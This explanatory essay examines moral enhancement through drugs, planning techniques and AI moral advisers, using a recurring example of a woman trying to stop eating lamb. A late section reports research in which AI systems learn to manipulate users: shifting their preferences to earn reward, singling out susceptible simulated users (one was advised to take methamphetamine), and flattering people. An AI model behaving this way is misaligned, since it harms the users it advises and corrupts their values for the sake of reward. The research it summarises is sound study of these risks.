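In 2012 the philosophers Matthew Liao, Anders Sandberg and Rebecca Roache proposed using medicine to help people give up meat, as a way to limit climate change, to which livestock farming contributes. They thought that some people would like to stop eating meat but lack the willpower because they enjoy the taste. A doctor might help by stimulating a person's immune system to react to proteins in beef, so that eating it became unpleasant. They also imagined a patch, like a nicotine patch, that would reduce the wearer's appetite for meat. They intended both treatments to be voluntary.

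An intolerance of beef wouldn't stop Anna from eating lamb, but suppose a doctor could make her intolerant of lamb too. Choosing this would be a form of precommitment, like paying the restaurant to lock in her order. It would make lamb less attractive to her without making her care more about animals.

A patch would help if Anna eats the roast because of the smell. If she eats it because she can't bear to disappoint her grandmother, a patch is the wrong remedy, since her appetite isn't the cause. An intolerance might still help, because her grandmother may more readily forgive her for refusing meat over a bad stomach than on principle, but Anna would then have one more thing to hide from her.

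### Better moral reasoning

In *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, Schaefer and Savulescu (2016) want to improve how people reach moral judgements without steering them towards particular ones. They have in mind people such as judges, jurors and officials, whose decisions ought to be right as often as possible. Building on early work by the philosopher John Rawls, they suggest improving people's logic, grasp of concepts, knowledge of facts, openness and empathy, and reducing their biases. Possible means include drugs, but teaching or an AI system might also work.

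Schaefer (2014), in *Moral Enhancement and Moral Disagreement*, gives a reason to favour helping people live by their own values. *Direct* moral enhancement tries to give people the beliefs, motives or conduct that the enhancer thinks are right, so an enhancer who is wrong spreads the mistake. *Indirect* moral enhancement improves processes that usually lead to better results, without assuming what those results will be. Schaefer's programme includes helping people avoid akrasia, because this lets them act on judgements they have reached for themselves.

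The table shows which kind of inconsistency each proposal addresses.

| Proposal | What would change | Inconsistency it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas | Emotions that obstruct good motives | A value–conduct gap in James' case, but the definition doesn't require one |
| Persson and Savulescu on dangerous technology | Altruism and the sense of justice | None |
| Persson and Savulescu on weak will, and Rakić | Motivation to do what one judges right | Akrasia |
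| Liao, Sandberg and Roache | Appetite for meat | A value–conduct gap, including akrasia |
| Schaefer and Savulescu | Moral reasoning | Contradictory beliefs and some preference cycles, but also the errors of consistent people |

None of these proposals would resolve a real value conflict, such as the one Anna faces if a refusal would hurt her grandmother.

### Whether clearer thinking would be enough

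Harris supports many kinds of enhancement, including cognitive enhancement, but he doubts that anyone should try to improve morality by acting directly on emotions. He thinks that a prejudice, unlike a fear of spiders, usually includes false beliefs about other people. The obvious remedies are education and better reasoning, which cognitive enhancement might help. Harris believes that education, public disapproval and legislation have greatly reduced racism over the past century, and he sees no need for drugs that might have unwanted effects.

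He also points out that wickedness is only one source of danger. Carelessness, incompetence, a new disease or an asteroid could also cause a catastrophe. Cognitive enhancement might help people deal with all of these, while moral enhancement would not help against an asteroid. Since nobody knows when moral enhancement will work, holding back cognitive enhancement until then would let people die whom faster research could have saved. Persson and Savulescu reply that they never recommended holding it back, and that people could pursue both. They say that finding a means of moral enhancement itself requires scientific progress.

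Harris has another reason for putting thought ahead of feeling. *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* quotes him as saying that anyone who claims to act morally must be ready to defend the act with reasons, and that "I just felt like it" would never be enough. Sometimes a person ought to hurt an attacker to protect somebody else, even if she doesn't want to, and a drug that only made her gentler could stop her.

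The main reply to Harris appeals to akrasia, or weakness of will. Harris himself writes that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should. Persson and Savulescu ask how cognitive enhancement could help people who already know what is right. In his later book *How to Be Good*, Harris says that a weak-willed person needs something like "stiffening the sinews", which he doesn't consider moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu answer that this can only mean strengthening the person's motivation, which is what they have been recommending.

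*What Do We Have to Lose?* mentions a theory that would support the case for this kind of enhancement. According to this theory, a moral belief moves a person to act only when she also has a matching desire or feeling, so someone could have all the right moral beliefs and still not act on them.

Douglas doubts that racial aversion always depends on false beliefs. He cites psychological studies in which people's automatic reactions to members of other races were unrelated to the stereotypes they believed. Even when an aversion comes from a false belief, it might be possible to weaken it without correcting the belief, just as painkillers relieve pain without removing its cause. Therapists can treat a fear of spiders by gradually exposing a patient to things that resemble them, without correcting any of the patient's beliefs about spiders.

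The success of the akrasia reply depends partly on what counts as cognitive. If cognitive enhancement includes better attention, it could help the people Aristotle described, who aren't using what they know. It would help Anna much less if she is fully aware of what she is eating when she takes another slice. Schwitzgebel and Rust also found that ethicists lived by their stated views no more consistently than other professors, which gives some reason to doubt that thinking about ethics is enough.

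Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, distinguishes between ensuring that people's morality improves and merely making them more motivated to be moral. Bennett's example of Himmler shows why this matters, because Himmler had plenty of motivation to follow his bad principles. So cognitive enhancement is probably not enough for people who already judge correctly, and stronger motivation is dangerous for people who don't. The reply from akrasia also doesn't show that strengthening motivation requires a drug. Whether it does depends on what drugs can do and how well other methods work.

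### What drugs and plans have done so far

In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues tested citalopram, an antidepressant that raises levels of the brain chemical serotonin, on 24 healthy volunteers. According to *Normal Human Variation*, the main result was that people who had taken the drug were less likely to approve of directly killing or harming someone to save more people, for example by pushing a person off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. They were also less likely to reject unfair offers in a game where rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing.

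A later experiment by Crockett's group had a similar result. It compared citalopram with a placebo in 89 people, who could give up money to reduce the number of electric shocks that they or a stranger would receive. On average, people on the placebo gave up about 44p to spare the stranger a shock and 35p to spare themselves one, while people on citalopram gave up about 73p and 60p. The people on citalopram valued avoiding harm more, but the increase was about as large for themselves as for the stranger, so they hadn't become noticeably less selfish.

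Whether any of this is a moral improvement depends on one's moral theory. Someone who thinks it right to kill one person to save five would say that citalopram made people's judgements worse. Accepting unfair offers may show a reluctance to hurt the other player, but it also lets that player get away with unfairness. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes the philosopher Nicholas Agar's warning that people who disagree about how morality works may never agree that a drug has enhanced it. The experiments also didn't test whether citalopram helped people live by standards they already held. They support the claim that drugs can change moral choices, which is weaker than the third premise.

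In 2012 Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues, including Savulescu, tested something closer to James' drug. They gave 36 white volunteers either a placebo or a single dose of propranolol, a heart drug that also dampens the bodily effects of fear. The volunteers then took a test of implicit racial bias, which measures how quickly people pair Black and white faces with pleasant and unpleasant words. The placebo group showed a bias against Black people and the propranolol group did not. The drug made no difference to the attitudes that volunteers reported when asked directly.

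This looks promising for James, who wants to get rid of a reaction, not a belief. But the study included only 36 people, and it measured how quickly they paired faces with words, which is very different from how a judge sentences defendants. In 2019 Patrick Forscher and colleagues combined 492 studies of ways to change people's scores on implicit tests. They found no evidence that changing the scores changed behaviour. Before relying on propranolol, James would need to know that it made his sentences fairer.

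There is much more evidence for a non-medical method. The psychologists Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran study *if-then plans*, in which a person decides in advance what she will do in a particular situation. Anna's might be "If my mother hands me the lamb, I'll pass it on and ask for the potatoes." She then doesn't have to decide at the table, when the smell of the roast is strongest.

In 2006 Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests and found that if-then plans improved people's success in reaching their goals by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of those without one. Strengthening people's intentions, as in Webb and Sheeran's experiments, had a little over half that effect on conduct. A 2024 analysis of 642 tests by Sheeran and colleagues found that plans had effects of between 0.27 and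 0.66, depending on the outcome. Most of the goals in such tests involve things like exercise, diet and study, so it is less certain that plans work as well when a person's family is watching. Still, plans address akrasia directly, because they are meant for people who have already decided what to do but have trouble doing it.

Medicine may help more when a craving is strong. In 2025 Christian Hendershot and colleagues published a randomised trial of semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, in 48 adults with alcohol use disorder. For nine weeks, participants had weekly injections of either a low dose or a placebo. Those taking semaglutide then drank less in a laboratory session where they could choose how much to drink. In daily life they reported weaker cravings and had fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they didn't drink on fewer days.

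This was treatment, not enhancement, because the participants had a disorder. But it suggests that a drug can weaken a desire without changing a person's mind about whether to act on it, which is what Frankfurt's unwilling addict would want. The researchers recruited people who were not seeking treatment, however, so some may not have resolved to drink less. The trial shows that the drug reduced participants' drinking, but not whether it brought their drinking closer to their own values, or how such a drug would affect a healthy person's appetite for lamb.

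### The freedom to do wrong

Harris takes his best-known objection from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks being able to do right is worthless without the freedom to do wrong, because there is no virtue in doing what one must. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller makes a similar point using Alex, the violent teenager in *A Clockwork Orange*. The authorities condition Alex to feel sick at the thought of violence, which leaves him unable to hurt people. Hauskeller thinks Alex has lost something valuable, even though his victims are better off.

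John Danaher replied in 2018 that the freedom to do wrong probably isn't good in itself. He compared it to a catalyst, because it makes good actions better and bad actions worse. On this view, Alex's assaults were worse because he chose them freely, and his freedom gave them no redeeming value. Danaher also doubted that moral enhancement would take this freedom away.

*A Clockwork Orange* is a poor model for most of the proposals. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* notes that someone who loses only the freedom to act on her immoral motives may still have them, and Douglas wouldn't then call the change a moral enhancement. Alex seems to be like this, since he still wants to hurt people. James' drug would weaken the bias itself, and Douglas argues that this would give James more freedom, because the bias gets in the way of what he is trying to do.

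Persson and Savulescu try to show that moral enhancement can't threaten freedom. If people can be free even when earlier causes fully determine what they do, then an enhanced person who always does what she thinks is good is as free as someone who is naturally virtuous. If people are free only when nothing fully determines what they do, then enhancement can't fully determine it either, so they stay free.

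The second half of this argument is incomplete, because a drug could reduce a person's freedom without removing it. Douglas admits that he might lose some freedom if an intervention gave him a powerful desire to donate to charity. He thinks better conduct could sometimes justify that loss. The risk to freedom seems smaller when an intervention weakens a desire that the person already disowns.

Persson and Savulescu defend a much greater restriction in a thought experiment about a computer called the God Machine. It monitors everyone's thoughts and changes the mind of anyone who is about to commit murder, torture or rape. Persson and Savulescu don't call this moral enhancement, because it improves nobody's motives. Harris compares life under the machine to slavery. They accept that it would remove some freedom, but think preventing such terrible crimes would justify the loss. Anna doesn't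 have to settle this dispute before putting on a patch, because she would be acting on her own decision.

### Whether virtue has to be earned

Anna may seem to deserve less credit for refusing the lamb if a patch has made it easy. Douglas allows that it might be better for Smith to improve himself through effort than with a pill. But Smith is only choosing whether to take the pill, and he can still make the effort if he takes it. He may even try harder once he finds that he enjoys acting on good motives.

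Douglas also argues that a person's motives can improve even if he did nothing to earn the improvement. He imagines a neo-Nazi who goes to an anti-Semitic rally and is so sickened by the other protesters that he loses much of his own hatred. Temperament is also partly luck, and few people think that a naturally patient father should wish for a worse temper so that he could earn his patience.

Credit also matters less to the people affected by someone's conduct. A defendant in James' court wants a fair sentence, and has little reason to care whether James became fair through years of struggle or by taking a tablet. The objection is stronger when a person values the struggle. If Anna wants to become someone who can refuse a roast unaided, a patch would make her refuse it without achieving what she wanted. She might then not endorse the result, in which case the fourth premise would be false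 for her.

### The fragility of moral dispositions

Changing moral dispositions could also make people worse. Fabiano (2018), in *Probing the risks of moral enhancement*, argues that these dispositions are complex and that interfering with them often has unexpected effects. For example, a drug that made people more cooperative could also make them more loyal to their own group, and so increase conflict between groups. Such changes might also be hard to reverse, because a drug that alters what a person wants may alter whether she wants to stop taking it.

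The right amount of an emotion also depends on the situation. Douglas points out that strong sympathy for victims helps a charity worker but could make a judge unfair. Harris worries that a drug meant to reduce hatred would also reduce the anger people rightly feel towards a torturer.

Improving one person's motives can make other people behave worse. Douglas describes two fishermen, Jack and Jim, who have agreed to limit their catch. Jim cares only about his own payoff, and he can tell whether Jack will keep the agreement. The table gives Jim's payoffs.

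| | Jim keeps to the limit | Jim overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| Jack keeps to the limit | 10 | 11 |
| Jack overfishes | 5 | 1 |

If Jack is going to overfish, Jim does better by holding back, which earns him 5, than by overfishing, which earns him 1. If moral enhancement makes Jack reliable, Jim earns 11 by overfishing and only 10 by keeping to the limit, so Jack's improvement leads Jim to break the agreement. Slightly different numbers reverse the effect. Suppose that overfishing would earn Jim only 9 when Jack keeps to the limit, and that when Jack overfishes, Jim would get 1 by holding back and 5 by joining in. Jim then does better by doing whatever Jack does, so making Jack reliable leads Jim to keep the agreement too. Nobody could tell whether enhancing Jack would help without knowing the situation he was in.

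Earlier attempts to improve people are also a warning. In 1969 the physiologist José Delgado, who had stopped a charging bull by electrically stimulating its brain, hoped his techniques could produce a "less cruel, happier, and better man". Within months, other scientists were recommending brain stimulation to put down civil rights riots, and doctors later used it to try to "cure" homosexuality.

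Douglas replies that although treatments can go wrong, doctors don't give up on medicine, but proceed carefully and try to make the treatments more precise. He thinks critics would have to show that attempts at moral enhancement usually make people worse, and that nobody has yet done the historical work to establish this. Fabiano still favours moral enhancement, but wants an account of the virtues to guide it, so that nobody strengthens one trait without regard to the others. Both replies are reasonable for small changes that a person can undo, such as an if-then plan that Anna can drop after one bad lunch. They are harder to accept for a permanent change in how cooperative a whole population is.

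### Changing institutions instead

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell agree that human morality needs to improve but doubt that biomedical enhancement is a good way to improve it. *Technological moral enhancement or traditional moral progress?* (Fabiano 2020) sets out their reply to the claim that evolution has left people too attached to their own groups. They argue that we can't infer from how a trait evolved how easily culture can change it now. Societies have abolished slavery and extended moral concern to outsiders, which suggests that culture can change this trait a great deal. Buchanan and Powell think people include outsiders more readily when they face less violence, scarcity and disease. If so, a government that makes people safer may also make them more moral.

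Fabiano answers that a trait can be flexible and still be very hard to change. Abolition took a long time and, in the United States, a civil war. He suggests a technology that helped slavery's defenders see enslaved people as their equals might have prevented that war. But those defenders would have had to agree to use it, and most of them were already living by their own values. His example is therefore a better argument for changing people's values than for helping them live by their existing ones.

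Inconsistency is more relevant to what has happened since. *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement* objects that Buchanan and Powell's evidence of progress includes official declarations of human rights, which are poor evidence of people's motives and behaviour. Some governments regularly violate those rights, and racist attitudes persist in countries that officially reject them. If many citizens accept an ideal of equality but fall short of it, their position is like James'. Reformers could still help them without a drug, for instance by hiding names on job applications so that employers have fewer chances to act on bias.

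Fabiano concludes that people should pursue both moral enhancement and traditional moral progress, because the dangers are too great to rely on either alone. The two approaches are compatible for Anna, too. If her mother cooks lentils instead of lamb, Anna won't have to refuse the meat. But Anna would have to ask her mother to do this, and an if-then plan for asking might help her more than one for refusing the lamb.

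## Using AI to help people live by their values

Anna might forget her plan, or talk herself out of it on the way to lunch. A friend or a phone app could remind her. Several philosophers have proposed a more ambitious tool, an *artificial moral adviser*, which is software that advises a person on moral choices, often based on her own stated values. Tubert and Tiehen give a reason to think that progress in aligning AI would also be progress towards this kind of help.

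### From an aligned AI to a better-aligned person

If people are misaligned with themselves, reducing that misalignment could be one form of human enhancement. Tubert and Tiehen see an especially close connection between solving the value alignment problem for AI and using AI for this kind of enhancement. They also think the approach has limits, because a moral revolution changes a society's moral standards and so involves departing from existing values.

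The smoker shows why there might be such a connection. Suppose a program's designers gave it good enough assumptions to work out that she wants to stop but gives in when she sees cigarettes on sale. It would then have learned what she values and where she fails, the two things someone would need to know to help her quit.

An AI that is aligned with Anna's values may not be able to help her live by them, because alignment is about what the AI itself does. Her shopping assistant accords with her values if it leaves lamb off her order, even if she goes on eating lamb at her parents' house. To change what she eats there, it would have to influence her, and that takes a different kind of knowledge. A doctor may know how much a patient wants to lose weight without knowing how to get him to eat less.

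Anna doesn't lack information about her values either, because when she is akratic she already knows what she thinks it best to do. A reminder just before lunch might work if she were like Aristotle's sleeping geometer, who has knowledge but isn't using it. It wouldn't help if she read it, agreed with it and still took a slice.

Anna might also object to the method. She cares about animals, but she may also care about eating lunch without a device monitoring her plate. An AI that respected all her values would have to respect this one too, so learning more about her values might leave it with fewer ways to help. And when two of her values conflict, the AI can't work out which to serve just by knowing both perfectly.

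An AI that knows a person's values can therefore improve her only if three other conditions hold: it can influence what she does, she wants it to do so in that way, and her values don't conflict on the matter. All three plausibly hold for the smoker on most days, but the third holds for Anna only on Sundays when a refusal would hurt nobody. Tubert has since written about the limitations of AI models as moral advisers, according to the University of Puget Sound.

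### Four designs for an adviser

In 2015 Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed a "moral AI" that would monitor, prompt and advise its user. It would track conditions that affect moral decisions, such as tiredness, and warn the user when they were likely to affect hers. It would also point out her biases and, if she asked, recommend a course of action based on her own moral values. Such a system might detect that Anna gives in mostly when she arrives hungry, and suggest that she eat something first. This would help with her value–conduct gap without requiring her to reconsider her values.

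Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, modelled their proposed AI adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's *ideal observer*. This imagined observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine everyone's experiences, has no personal stake or passions, and judges consistently. Firth thought that moral statements are about how such an observer would react. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would also be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but it would take account of the user's own principles and values, so two users could get different advice about the same meal.

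An AI adviser that reasons consistently runs into difficulty when its user's values are inconsistent. Suppose Anna tells it that eating meat is always wrong and that eating meat at family meals is permissible. In standard logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so an adviser that simply reasoned from her principles could recommend anything. The adviser therefore has to find the contradiction before it gives advice.

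Giubilini and Savulescu want the adviser to help people reach *reflective equilibrium*. In the narrow version, a person adjusts her principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. In the wide version, she also considers competing principles and the theories behind them. The adviser could point out that Anna won't buy a chicken sandwich but eats lamb on Sundays. She could then refuse the lamb or, as Hare would have suggested, amend her principle to allow it. Either change would bring her into equilibrium, so an adviser that aimed only for a good fit would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

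Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers objected in 2020 that advisers like these leave the user too little to do once she has supplied her values. They proposed a Socratic assistant, named after Socrates because he questioned people about what they claimed to know. It would check the user's facts, ask her to clarify her concepts, and test the logic of her arguments. It would also point out her limitations and advise her on how to carry out her decisions. Only this advice on carrying out decisions is aimed directly at akrasia, since the other tasks help her decide better rather than follow through.

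In *AI Moral Enhancement* (2023), Richard Volkman and Katleen Gabriels also oppose treating an AI as an oracle that reliably gives the right answers, because doing so assumes that people already know many things they are still working out. For moral education, they prefer several "AI mentors" that draw on different traditions of wisdom. Anna might hear from one mentor that stressed duties to parents and another that stressed compassion for animals, which would help her understand her conflict better but not resolve it.

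The most personal design comes from Giubilini, Savulescu and three co-authors, who suggested in 2024 that a language model could learn from a person's writing and other information about her. It would infer her values and preferences, including ones that had shifted, and show them to her. They hoped this would give people self-knowledge and help them think about who they want to become.

Such a model would be only as good as its data. If it learned only from Anna's messages to her colleagues, it would describe a contented vegetarian. Adding her messages to her brother might reveal that she complains about herself every other Monday, which could teach her something. The model could also mislead her. In Hall, Johansson and Strandberg's experiment, many people accepted and defended moral opinions that they had never expressed, so if the model wrongly described Anna as having always put her family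 first, she might agree and start explaining why. Showing her the dated messages behind its conclusion would be safer.

The designs differ most in what they do after finding an inconsistency.

| Design | If Anna eats what she thinks she should refuse | If her values conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Savulescu and Maslen's moral AI | Warns her about the conditions in which she gives in, and prompts her | Recommends an action based on the values she gave it |
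| Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser | Points out that her conduct doesn't fit her principles | Helps her adjust principles and judgements until they fit |
| Lara and Deckers' Socratic assistant | Advises her on carrying out her decision | Questions her and leaves the choice to her |
| Giubilini and colleagues' personalised model | Shows her the pattern in her own record | Shows her how she has handled it before, and asks who she wants to be |

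### Anna consults two advisers

Suppose Anna tries an adviser that applies her stated values. On Friday she tells it that eating animals is wrong and that she should take a full part in family lunches. It replies that she can't do both this Sunday and asks which comes first. She puts the animals first, so it tells her to refuse the roast and drafts a message asking her mother for a vegetarian dish. On Sunday it sends her a reminder just before the meat is served. If her appetite is usually what makes her give in, this might be all the help she needs.

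A month later her grandmother comes home from hospital and insists on cooking the lamb herself. Anna hasn't changed her ranking, so the adviser again tells her to refuse. It has applied her values just as she stated them, but she stated them on a Friday when everyone was well. Better advice would have to take into account that she meant the ranking only for ordinary Sundays, which she didn't realize herself until this occasion arose.

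An adviser that only asks Anna questions would take longer. It asks whether her grandmother has ever said that a refusal would hurt her, and Anna realises that she has been guessing. It asks whether taking a full part in lunch has to include eating the roast, and she remembers a cousin who has avoided meat for years because of his stomach. Nobody thinks he takes any less part in the lunch. She decides to ring her grandmother. If she learns from the call that a refusal really would hurt, she will know what she has to choose between, and the adviser will have left the choice to her.

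Questions can also lead someone to abandon a good resolution. If Anna consults this adviser at the table, while she can smell the lamb, and it asks "What exactly do you mean by *wrong*?", she may decide that one slice doesn't count. It would be sensible for the adviser to question her on Friday, when she can think calmly, and just remind her of her resolution on Sunday. She would need a way to overrule the reminder, because occasionally something happens at lunch that she ought to take into account.

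*Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes proposals in which one of the adviser's tasks is to identify moral dilemmas. This could become tiresome. If Anna's shopping assistant found a dilemma in every purchase, she would soon turn it off.

### Whether people follow an AI's advice

An adviser can fail if people ignore it or follow it too readily. In 2022 Yuxin Liu, Adam Moore, Jamie Webb and Shannon Vallor argued that the designs for such advisers make two mistaken assumptions about moral psychology, that a user has fixed values that the adviser can attune itself to and that she will respond to its advice as its designers expect. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports a similar criticism, that experience, culture and other people continually reshape a person's values, and concludes that advisers should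 encourage reflection and not act as authorities.

Evidence suggests that people are wary of such advisers when asked about them. In 2025 Simon Myers and Jim Everett published four studies with about 2,600 participants, who trusted moral advice from an AI less than the same advice from a person. Even participants who agreed with the AI's advice expected to disagree with the AI more in future than with a human adviser.

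Advice may still influence people who say they distrust it. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked 767 Americans to judge a case in which one life could be sacrificed to save five. Each participant first read an answer from ChatGPT, which sometimes argued for such a sacrifice and sometimes against it. Participants tended to agree with whichever answer they had read, even when they knew that a chatbot had written it. About 80% said they would have judged the case the same way without the answer, but participants underestimated its influence on them.

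Krügel and colleagues found that ChatGPT's advice shifted people's judgements about runaway-trolley dilemmas, even when they were told its source. This undermines the idea that a warning label is enough. But the results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that ChatGPT corrupts its users' moral judgement. Few people have a settled view about these dilemmas, so a well-written paragraph from anybody might have moved them. The experiment also recorded judgements, not actions.

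In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) found in two studies with 1,925 participants that advice from ChatGPT influenced decisions about as much as expert advice did. It influenced some decisions less, particularly those based on negative emotions, and advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect. People who were especially afraid of being wrong were more easily influenced, but this was unrelated to how much they trusted AI. So Anna can't rely on her scepticism of AI to protect her from its influence.

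Fewer experiments have measured what people go on to do. In a trial that Lennart Luettgau and colleagues reported in 2025, with 2,302 people in Britain, some participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with the language model GPT-4o. Three-quarters of them later said they had followed its advice, but after two or three weeks their well-being was no better than that of a comparison group. They may also have overstated how much they followed the advice, as the professors did when reporting how they handled their emails.

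Nils Köbis and colleagues tested conduct more directly in an experiment, also from 2025. Participants earned more money for reporting higher rolls of a die, so they could gain by lying. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they could hand the task to a machine and tell it how far to favour profit over accuracy, only 12% to 16% were honest. They didn't have to ask the machine to lie, which may have made the result easier to live with. An assistant that acts for a person can therefore widen the gap between her values and her conduct, by letting her get what she wants without looking closely at how.

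Neither experiment tested an adviser designed to help people live by their own values. To test one, researchers could ask people what they value, give half of them an adviser and the other half a written if-then plan, and then compare what both groups did, preferably using receipts or other records. The plan is a fair comparison because it is free and evidence already supports it. If people with the adviser did no better at living by their values, the advice would be no more effective than a written plan. If they followed the adviser even when it contradicted the values they had given, they would be trusting it too much.

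### Advice that changes with the question

Advice that varies for no good reason could make Anna less consistent. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested three language models for such variation. They used four situations: lying to a dying mother with dementia about her husband's death, dividing a library budget, choosing between two hospital programmes, and dismissing an employee who has shown remorse. For each, they wrote three prompts in terms of duties, three in terms of consequences and three in terms of virtues. They ended every prompt by asking whether "this" was morally correct.

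They then had AI agents and human annotators translate the answers into formal logic so they could look for contradictions. They compared two answers only if both came from the same model, about the same situation, in response to the same kind of moral language. Each such combination had three answers, and therefore three pairs, for a total of 108 pairs.

Nokhiz and colleagues report contradiction rates of up to 78%. That figure is seven pairs out of nine, from one situation, the mother with dementia, with prompts about duty. Over the whole experiment, their figures for individual models imply 19 contradictory pairs out of 108, or about 18%. They print averages of 22% for prompts about consequences and about 14% for prompts about virtues, but the individual figures give 19% and 8%. In the library case, no model contradicted itself when the prompts were about duties or virtues.

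Some of these contradictions are doubtful. In one prompt about the library case, money for small rural branches would bring an enormous benefit, while in another, sharing money evenly would reduce total library use. These prompts describe different consequences, so someone who cared only about consequences should answer them differently. In the dementia case, one model answered once that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and another time that it depends on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues counted this as a conflict, but both answers could be true.

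The three models were also small, with between 7 and 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), so we can't tell from the results how larger systems would do. But the experiment identifies a danger for Anna, because she writes her own prompts. On Friday she might ask whether it is wrong to eat an animal for pleasure, and on Sunday whether it is unkind to reject food that a frail old woman has spent all morning preparing. If the adviser accepts both descriptions, Anna can get permission for whatever she already wants to do.

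She could check for this by writing the question on Friday and asking it again in the same words on Sunday. She could also describe the lunch from her grandmother's point of view and then from the lamb's. If the advice changes when the facts haven't, it depends on her wording. A change may be appropriate, though, if she has added a fact, such as her grandmother's illness.

### Losing the habit of deciding

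Even a reliable adviser could make its user worse at deciding without it. Vallor called this *moral deskilling* in 2015. She thought people acquire practical wisdom by making moral decisions repeatedly, so technology that makes those decisions for them could deprive them of practice. If the adviser always drafts Anna's messages to her mother, Anna may never learn to refuse a dish kindly in person.

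Most of the evidence for deskilling concerns skills other than moral ones. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Without the AI, the doctors found at least one of the growths they were looking for in 28% of patients before it was introduced and in 22% afterwards. The researchers didn't assign doctors to use AI at random, so something else may also have changed. The idea that people lose moral skills in the same way is still a guess, though a reasonable one.

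Defenders of the Socratic assistant can reply that it gives people more practice, because they have to answer its questions themselves. This is a good reply for deliberation but a less convincing one for willpower, because discussing a dish doesn't teach anyone to pass it along without taking any. Not every loss of skill matters, either. Anna has probably forgotten most of her friends' phone numbers, and if an adviser reliably kept her from eating lamb, the animals would benefit just as much as if she had resisted without help.

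The loss would show on a Sunday when her phone was dead. If she did worse than before she had the adviser, it had been replacing her ability rather than adding to it. She could test this by leaving her phone at home once a month. If she wants to be able to refuse a roast unaided, the adviser should say less as she improves.

### Changing the values to fit the conduct

An adviser could also make Anna consistent by persuading her that eating the lamb is not wrong. She would then live by her values every Sunday without changing what she ate.

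In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues point out that most approaches to alignment treat a person's preferences as fixed, although an AI may influence them. A system rewarded for satisfying preferences can then earn that reward by changing them into ones that are easier to satisfy, even if no designer intended this.

Suppose Anna thinks it is wrong to eat lamb, which her family serves at 26 lunches a year. Her AI adviser gets one point for each lunch at which what she eats accords with her values. If it helps her refuse the lamb, it succeeds 16 times and gets 16 points. If it instead spends the first six lunches persuading her that eating lamb is acceptable, she eats lamb at all 26 but sees nothing wrong with it from the seventh onwards. The adviser then gets 20 points if the designer counts the values Anna holds at each lunch,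 but none if the designer counts her original values.

| Values that count | Points for helping her refuse | Points for talking her round |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has in January | 16 | 0 |
| Those she has at each lunch | 16 | 20 |
| Those she has in December | 16 | 26 |

Counting the values she holds at each lunch rewards the adviser for changing her mind, though it seems the most respectful choice because it lets her change it herself. Counting only the values she held in January removes that incentive, but if she reconsiders for good reasons in March, the adviser will hold her to her old opinion for the rest of the year.

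Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment, and each one either tended to permit influence that people wouldn't want or was too averse to risk. A partial remedy is to have the system look only a short way ahead. The adviser would lose points over six lunches before it benefited from persuading Anna, so if it considered only the next lunch, it would have no reason to begin. This wouldn't help if a single conversation were enough to persuade her.

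Later in 2024 Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate them. In one conversation, a model told a recovering methamphetamine addict to take a small dose to get through his working week. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to pick them out and behaved properly with everyone else. The average score for the quality of a model's advice could be high even while it harmed the people who most needed help. Because the users were simulated, the study shows that training can produce this behavior but doesn't show how often it happens to real people.

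Simple flattery can move real people in this direction. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported two experiments in 2025 with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a language model. Participants who got answers that took their side became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again, so a company that trained its adviser on customers' ratings would encourage flattery.

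It can be acceptable for an adviser to affect what someone values, as friends, books and children do. In another paper from 2024, Tubert and Tiehen discuss "existential choices", which transform what a person most deeply values, and regard the capacity to make them as part of human intelligence. An adviser that protected Anna's present values from every influence would hinder such choices.

The change is more suspicious if the gap between Anna's values and her conduct closes while her conduct stays the same. Batson's students did something similar without any AI when they lowered their standards after breaking them. A researcher who recorded only whether Anna's meals matched her values would count this as a success, so he would need to record the meals and the values separately. If she ate lamb as often as before and had only stopped minding, he should ask what changed her mind.

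Anna could keep a dated note, in her own words, of what she thinks about eating meat and why. If her view has changed by December, she can read the note alongside her conversations with the adviser. A new fact about farming or something her grandmother told her might justify the change. If she finds only the adviser's repeated assurances that one slice makes no difference, she has reason to return to the view she wrote down.

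## When making a person more consistent makes things worse

Anna's note is worth returning to only if the view she wrote down was good. A mother in a Chinese village in 1850 might have written that a good mother binds her daughter's feet, but kept loosening the bandages because she couldn't bear the girl's crying. An adviser designed to help her live by her values would have told her to close this value–conduct gap by pulling the bandages tight.

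### Improvement that changes the standard

In the second half of their 2023 paper, Tubert and Tiehen argue that alignment can't deliver every kind of moral improvement. Their example is a moral revolution. The reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Aligning people with a set of values brings them closer to those values.
2. A moral revolution replaces some of those values with others.
3. People who go through a moral revolution therefore end up misaligned with the values they held before.
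4. A method that only brings people closer to the values they already hold can't produce this result.

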